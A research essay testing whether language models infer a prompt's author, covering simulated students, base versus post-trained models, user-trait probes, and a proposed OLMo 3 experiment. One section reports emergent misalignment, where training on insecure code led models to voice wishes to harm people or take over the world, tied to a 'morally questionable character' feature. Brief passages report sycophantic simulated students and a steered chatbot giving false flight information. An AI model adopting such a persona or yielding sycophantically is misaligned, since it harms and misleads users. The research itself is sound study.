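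Programming errors show the same weakness. In *Synthetic Students* (2024), MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add bugs to correct programs, then compared the bugs with 18 kinds of mistake from a large study of students' Java code. With no guidance, 68.8% of GPT-4's outputs contained none of the listed mistakes. That figure understates how realistic the bugs were, because it includes off-by-one errors, which students often make but which weren't on the list. When the prompt described the students' mistakes and how common each was, the share fell to 9.6%. GPT-4 also often added a comment pointing out the bug, which a student who made the mistake by accident couldn't do. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were less like those of real students on problems that students found harder.

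A role can also break down during a conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines 130 conversations between teachers and simulated primary school pupils, all chosen because the pupil had departed from its assigned profile. Most lapses involved knowing or understanding too much. When the researchers recreated some of these lapses, GPT-5.3-chat broke its profile in a subtraction lesson 61.7% of the time when given only the teacher's question, and 70–90% of the time when also given the earlier conversation. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that simulated students gave up their assigned wrong answers at nearly the same high rate whatever feedback the teacher gave. A real student should change their mind more often when the feedback addresses the misunderstanding.

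Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally followed the profile more closely, whereas Balog and Bakken's stronger models were less realistic. The prompts may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues specified what the pupil knew and misunderstood, while Balog and Bakken gave only an age and a school grade. The list of common bugs also helped GPT-4 by giving it specific mistakes to make. Post-trained models seem better at making specified mistakes than at working out which mistakes a weak writer would make.

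### Base models as predictors of people

Most of these studies tested only post-trained models, so they can't show that post-training caused the problem. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. The researchers collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model gave to people's actual responses. The base model predicted those responses better in almost every comparison.

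The effects were small: instruction tuning worsened prediction by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and training for reasoning worsened it by 0.14. But the gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

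Post-trained models also give more predictable answers, but this can't be the whole explanation. If they had only become more certain of the same top choices, the accuracy of those choices would not have changed, but it did. Further training doesn't always make models less human-like. A model fine-tuned on some of the experiments improved by 0.28 on new ones, so the effect depends on what developers train for.

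Telling the model a participant's age, education and other details made almost no difference, even for base models. The transcript already contained the participant's earlier responses, which probably predict that person's behavior better than their age does, so this result may not count against author inference.

Kang and colleagues found a similar difference in dialogue. Base models assigned about the same probability to human text as to their own output, while post-trained models assigned human text a much lower probability than their own. In the best simulations, a base model wrote several possible replies and a post-trained model chose one. The post-trained model was apparently better at recognising what a person might say than at writing it.

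### Insecure code and the character who writes it

Fine-tuning can also change who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to answer simple programming requests with insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Under the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. Someone who inserts security flaws without being asked is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious, and the language model's behaviour changes accordingly.

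Most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught, not malicious, so author inference might predict a clumsy Assistant rather than a hostile one. Which one it predicts may depend on how consistent the flaws are. Suppose a careless programmer writes insecure code 40% of the time and a saboteur always does. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of sabotage by 1/0.4, or 2.5. Even if careless programmers are a thousand times more common than saboteurs, ten insecure examples in a row make sabotage about 9.5 times as likely as carelessness.

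Even a helpful programmer would write insecure code if the user explicitly asked for it, so code written in response to such a request reveals little about the writer's intentions. Marks and colleagues report that the broad misalignment no longer appears when every training example includes this request. Copying alone doesn't easily explain the difference, because the code is essentially the same with or without the request.

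Training a model to use outdated names for birds led it to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by giving the number of US states as 38. In GPT-4o, emergent misalignment strengthened an internal feature that is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Amplifying the feature increased the misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it had the opposite effect.

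These explanations came largely after the results. If the model trained on insecure code had merely become careless, the persona selection model could have explained that too, because careless programmers are common. Predictions made before an experiment would be stronger evidence. The experiments also concern fine-tuning, which changes the Assistant itself. Sun and colleagues placed irrelevant security flaws in neighbouring applications and found that insecure code in the context has a much narrower effect on current agents.

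### A persona from the start of pre-training

If the Assistant is made from characters in the pre-training data, developers could add a suitable character to that data. Minder and colleagues did this with a method they call synthetic persona pretraining. They had another model write short first-person reflections based on a written set of values, then inserted these after a special marker in about 10% of the training documents. Post-training then taught the model to answer users in the same voice. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens.

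The timing of the reflections mattered for values. Models trained on them throughout pre-training scored 18 percentage points higher than an ordinary model on moral dilemmas that the training didn't cover, while models trained on them only near the end showed no improvement. In a smaller experiment the gain was about 2 points, so the benefit may grow with scale.

Much of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared when the post-training answers were ordinary ones that didn't match the persona. In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the written values. The model still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while a model without the reflections never cited them. Part of the Assistant's behaviour had therefore come from the character in pre-training.

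Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training selects the Assistant's persona but can't install values that the model didn't learn in pre-training. That goes further than their evidence, because they post-trained only on example conversations, without reinforcement learning. Their method also targeted values rather than skill and left general ability mostly unchanged. A similar experiment on competence would show the character in the pre-training data doing unusually careful work, then test whether the Assistant is also careful.

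## Author inference against simpler explanations

Assistant training may weaken the link between prompt quality and output quality, but it doesn't explain why the link exists. Most experiments on code, labels and questions fit more than one explanation. They can still narrow the choice, because the explanations differ on which flaws in a prompt should affect the output and what should cancel that effect.

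### Where the predictions differ

If a model infers the author, signs of carelessness in one respect should lower the quality of its output in others, since both depend on the same person. Suppose the careless programmers in the earlier example misspell something in half of their comments, and the careful ones in a fifth. One misspelled comment multiplies the odds of carelessness by 2.5, which raises the chance of a bug in the next function from 22.5% to 30%. A comment without mistakes would instead lower it from 22.5% to 18.5%. A bug in the prompt has a larger effect than a misspelling, because it is stronger evidence of careless programming.

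If the file credibly shows that someone else wrote the next function, and that person's skill is unrelated to the first programmer's, author inference predicts that the chance of a bug will return to 22.5%, even after three buggy functions. It also predicts that the model has an internal estimate of the writer's competence, and that changing this estimate changes the quality of the output.

Surface continuation predicts the same types of errors as in the prompt, mostly where the prompt closely resembles the task. Naming a new author should make no difference, because the text to copy is still there. Under task inference, a model should adopt any consistent rule that fits the examples, even one that makes its answers wrong. Confusion predicts a broad decline in performance that depends on how hard the prompt is to interpret, regardless of who wrote it.

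| Case | Result | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Random chess openings | A skill vector restored half of the lost performance | Author inference, or a record of how good the moves have been |
| Buggy examples, Codex | Varied bugs made the code for an unrelated problem worse | Author inference or task inference |
| Buggy beginning of a function | Models usually carried on as if the code were correct | Failure to notice the bug |
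| Author names, Copilot | Neither name had a clear effect | None |
| Insecure function nearby, Copilot | The same flaw appeared in 17 of 18 suggestions | Surface continuation |
| Irrelevant security flaws, recent agents | Security changed little and inconsistently | Surface continuation |
| Swapped labels | Larger models reversed their answers | Task inference, partly through copying |
| Random labels | Accuracy fell although there was no rule to learn | Author inference, copying or lost information |
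| False running totals | Errors increased, but in a similar task a false count did not spoil other sums | Confusion about the total |
| Typing errors | Unnatural typos did more harm than natural ones | Confusion |
| Novice personas | Accuracy fell, but less than the role would suggest | Following instructions |
| Less educated users, Claude 3 Opus | Accuracy fell and refusals rose | Adjusting to the reader |

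The best evidence for author inference, from chess and Codex, comes from models without assistant training. The clearest tests of whether one kind of flaw affects another used irrelevant security flaws and false counts. Both found little or no effect, but they used post-trained models and don't rule out a modest effect. Serval's results are compatible with an increase of one-third, which is how much the misspelled comment adds in the example.

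Researchers have hardly tested how changing the author affects a model's output. Tsui came closest by comparing errors in the user's message with errors in the model's own reply, but factors other than author inference can also make an assistant treat the two differently.

### What models represent about their users

Experiments on models' activations test the third prediction more directly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. Because real conversations with these labels were not available, they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write thousands of conversations with imaginary users. They added the words "I think the education of this user is" to each conversation and trained probes on the activations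 at the last word. On 900 new conversations, the probes identified which of three education levels the user had with up to 96% accuracy.

That figure probably overstates how well the model would judge real people. When the researchers used GPT-4 to label the same conversations, it couldn't reliably identify a user's education unless the user stated it. The probes may have learned how language models portray educated and uneducated people, which may differ from how those people write.

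To test whether the representation affects replies, the researchers pushed the activations towards one trait or its opposite and had GPT-4 match each pair of replies to the two traits. For education, it matched all 30 pairs correctly. Most of the questions invited different advice for different people, so a changed reply was not necessarily an error. But when the researchers set the representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot falsely said that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

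However, accuracy often doesn't depend on the user's education. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* compared "very educated" with "very uneducated" users on several reasoning tests and found no significant difference in accuracy. On average, models were 0.1% more accurate for the uneducated users.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied competence itself. They averaged a model's activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", and subtracted:

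expertise vector = average activations for experts − average activations for novices

Adding the vector made the answers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B harder to read, and subtracting it made them easier. One would expect this if the models were adjusting to their reader. The researchers measured sentence length and vocabulary, not correctness.

The same vector also affected judgments about other people. Fuentes and Mueller had models decide whether to hire each of 111 applicants for an IT job. Subtracting the vector lowered the hiring rate from 78.4% to 52.7% for Gemma 2 9B and from 95.3% to 41.2% for Llama 3 8B. The vector came only from users' descriptions of themselves, so the models may have a fairly general representation of competence. Author inference would need a representation like this, but the experiment doesn't show that the models apply it to the writer whose text they are continuing.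 The evidence is weaker for Llama, which seems to have relied on other attributes in its unsteered hiring decisions.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a method for both reading and changing a model's representation of its user. Changing the intent that a model attributed to its user changed whether the model refused the same harmful request.

### Truthful and untruthful sources

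Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, come closer to describing inference about who writes the answer. They propose that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style, and that a model groups these sources into a truthful persona. In their account, the model can then infer from a question which persona is likely to answer it.

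Joshi and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, as it processed questions from TruthfulQA. Before Alpaca began its answer, the probes predicted whether that answer would be true, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65%, above chance. The topic of the question doesn't fully explain this, since the probes beat chance within five of the six largest categories. But a question with a false premise is more likely to get a false answer from anyone, and the researchers accept that the probes may have detected such premises.

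They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions. This raised the share of true answers on 164 other questions about unrelated facts from 39.0% to 74.4%, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 9.8%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help. Some of the gain may come from habits that suit this test, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers made no clear difference, but training on false answers lowered the share of true answers from 54.2% to 30.7%.

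Joshi and colleagues provide the cleanest test, using a small model trained on arithmetic. Each equation began with a token naming its source, and each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. One group of sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and the other at most 20%. The researchers then introduced sources that the model had seen using only three of the four operators. For the fourth operator, the model predicted true answers from a truthful source and false answers from an untruthful one. This pattern did not appear when the original sources were each truthful about different operators.

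Author inference predicts this transfer from one kind of error to another, and the model learned it only when the training data contained sources that were consistently truthful or untruthful. Probes recovered the true answer in 92–100% of equations and the false answer in 79–96%, regardless of which source the equation named. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one. However, the token naming the source was in the prompt, so the model never had to infer the source from the rest of the text.

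### A feature for errors in code

Researchers can search large models for such representations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet. One of about a million features was active when a Python function contained the misspelled variable "rihgt". It also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to typos in English prose.

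When the researchers forced the feature to a high value, Claude predicted an error message for code that had no bug. When they forced it to a strongly negative value, Claude predicted the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug. When they also added a marker for a new line of code to the prompt, Claude rewrote the code correctly.

The feature therefore seems to represent an error in the code. A feature for a careless writer should also respond to typos in prose, and raising its activation should lead to worse code rather than an error message. Templeton and colleagues suspect that the model has many features for different kinds of error. The model could use these features as evidence about the writer, but the experiments don't show that it does.

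The GPT-4o feature for morally questionable characters looks more like a representation of a writer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the feature also responds to prompts that try to turn the assistant into a different character, and argues that it represents a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. Those traits are moral, so this supports the idea that the model represents a persona more than the idea that it estimates skill.

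### Information that the answers do not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model writes. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were by a person or an AI. He measured performance with d′, which is 0 if the model can't tell the two kinds of text apart and negative if it ranks them the wrong way round.

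Probes on the activations reached a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, enough to rank 83% of human–AI pairs correctly, and 3.70 for textbook summaries, enough to rank nearly all correctly. The models' own answers were often at or below chance. After post-training, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on newspaper articles. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average when the prompt stayed the same.

The probes, too, may have found only surface features of the text. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 1.73 on the chat messages, better than the median probe, and probes trained on newspaper articles usually ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. Similarly, *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) reports that probes could tell human-written text from machine-translated text at a model's first layer, where little processing has taken place. A probe for a writer's skill should therefore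 outperform simple word counts and work on more than one kind of text.

Laubrock's results are weaker evidence against author inference than they may seem, because he asked models to name the kind of author rather than to continue the author's text. In his pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified at most 7% and 14%, respectively, of their own chat messages as AI-written. A model might similarly write like a careless programmer without being able to say that the programmer was careless. Asking the model about the author can't show whether it does this.

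### Familiar prompts

Poor prompts may also do worse simply because their wording is unfamiliar. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) wrote instructions for nine tasks and used paraphrasing and translation to expand them to roughly 100 or more per task. They then measured how unpredictable each version's text was for four base models. For sorting news articles by topic, OPT 175B was 40.9% accurate when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% when asked for "the most accurate label". The correlation between unpredictability and accuracy on this task was −0.77. Both prompts are in competent English, so the writer's apparent skill is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy.

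The pattern was weaker across seven classification tasks and four models. More surprising prompts went with worse performance in 23 of the 28 task-model pairs, and the correlation was statistically significant in 16 of those. For film reviews, the smallest model did significantly better with more surprising prompts.

Familiarity is a serious alternative explanation for the results with misspelled questions and strange chess positions. It is less convincing for the Codex results, because other experiments found that code models predict common bugs and badly structured programs at least as well as good code. But nobody has measured how predictable the Codex prompts themselves were. Gonen and colleagues varied only the wording of reasonable instructions, so their results show that familiarity matters but not that it accounts for every effect of quality.

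### The failed Bayesian test

Falck and colleagues raise a separate objection to the Bayesian form of author inference. They found that models' forecasts drift as the models generate more data for themselves. They gave models 50 binary outcomes, like coin flips, and had them continue the sequence. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over 25 further outcomes, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more common over 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, most models failed even on shorter runs. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian predictor's would.

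Long runs are a demanding test, since a model with a 1% chance of leaving the task at each step has a 63% chance of leaving it within 100 steps. Falck and colleagues partly allowed for this by keeping the runs short and removing outliers, so leaving the task probably doesn't explain all the violations.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that the models are not exactly Bayesian and measure how much this worsens their predictions. They gave Qwen2.5 models 256 binary outcomes and compared the next prediction with the ideal one, after an adjustment that kept every outcome possible. The loss was 0.020 bits above the ideal for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits above it for the 14-billion-parameter model. In the example of the two programmers, knowing who wrote each function reduces the loss by about 0.14 bits, so errors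 of this size would still leave most of the benefit.

The test is also less relevant to a source file or a conversation, where order carries information because a programmer may get tired or hand the work to a colleague. But near-ideal forecasts of coin flips don't support author inference either, because a model can make them by counting heads and tails.

### Inference by copying

Counting may be how a model carries out author inference. In the example, the evidence about the programmer depends only on the number of buggy functions, *b*, and clean functions, *c*:

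log₂(odds of carelessness) = 3*b* − 0.66*c*

When bugs are the only evidence, a model that tracks this sum makes the same predictions as one that represents a programmer.

Attention heads are well suited to collecting such evidence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads not only continue repeated sequences but also play a major part in in-context learning generally. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) describes "statistical" induction heads in models trained on random sequences. Earlier research found that these heads come close to the best possible Bayesian prediction. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a proof that a two-layer transformer can average over several possible structures for a sequence, weighting each by its probability. It also cites evidence that trained models approximate this.

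Disabling copying heads therefore can't rule out author inference, because these heads can carry different kinds of information. If a head retrieves the tokens of an unsafe database command, the model is continuing surface patterns in the text. If heads retrieve the fact that earlier functions contained errors, and later layers use it to predict other kinds of errors, the model has done much of what author inference requires. The heads that Halawi and colleagues found copied the labels of similar examples, which is closer to continuing surface patterns.

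A harder problem for author inference is that almost any result fits some imaginary author. To make a testable prediction, researchers would have to measure beforehand how strongly different flaws correlate in the training data.

### A test that would separate the explanations

OLMo 3 would suit such a test because its developers released its training data and checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Before testing the model, researchers could sample its code data and measure how much more often bugs occur in files with misspelled comments. This would give them the effect size to expect under author inference.

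Each prompt would then contain three functions followed by the start of an unrelated fourth. The researchers would sample at a temperature of 1, so that modest changes in probability remain visible, and record whether the fourth function works and what kind of error it contains. The table shows the expected results relative to a prompt with three ordinary, correct functions.

| Earlier functions | Author inference | Surface continuation | Task inference | Confusion |
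|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code, misspelled comments | More bugs | More misspellings only | More misspellings only | Little change, since the code is clear |
| Varied, unrelated bugs | More bugs of many kinds | Few extra bugs | More bugs, if the task seems to be writing flawed code | More bugs, if the code is hard to interpret |
| Odd but correct code, as surprising as the buggy code | Little change | Odd style only | Odd style only | As many extra bugs as after buggy code |
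| Varied bugs, with a different author credited for the new function | Little change | Same as without the credit | Same, unless a new author suggests a new task | Same as without the credit |

The last row needs two controls. The first uses a credit line of the same form but repeats the original author's name, since any break in the file might weaken copying. The second puts the same change of author after a set of correct functions. The names should be invented so that the model has no information about either person.

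If misspellings raised the bug rate from 18.5% to 30%, as in the invented example, about 220 independent problems per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect half as large would require roughly four times as many problems. Repeated samples for one problem can't replace independent problems, and the Copilot study's reliance on them is a weakness.

The researchers could also train a probe to detect skill, using code by contest programmers with known ratings, and compare it with a classifier based on word frequencies. They could copy a precaution from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which tests for a writer's age or first language only on documents that don't state or directly imply the answer. If the probe detected lower skill after misspelled comments, they could then push the model's activations back towards high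 skill. If author inference causes the extra bugs, this should remove them, while a random push of the same size should not.

Running the test on each checkpoint would show at what stage any effect disappears. If buggy examples lowered quality but neither misspellings nor a new author's name had any effect, even in the base model, author inference would be a poor explanation of the Codex result.
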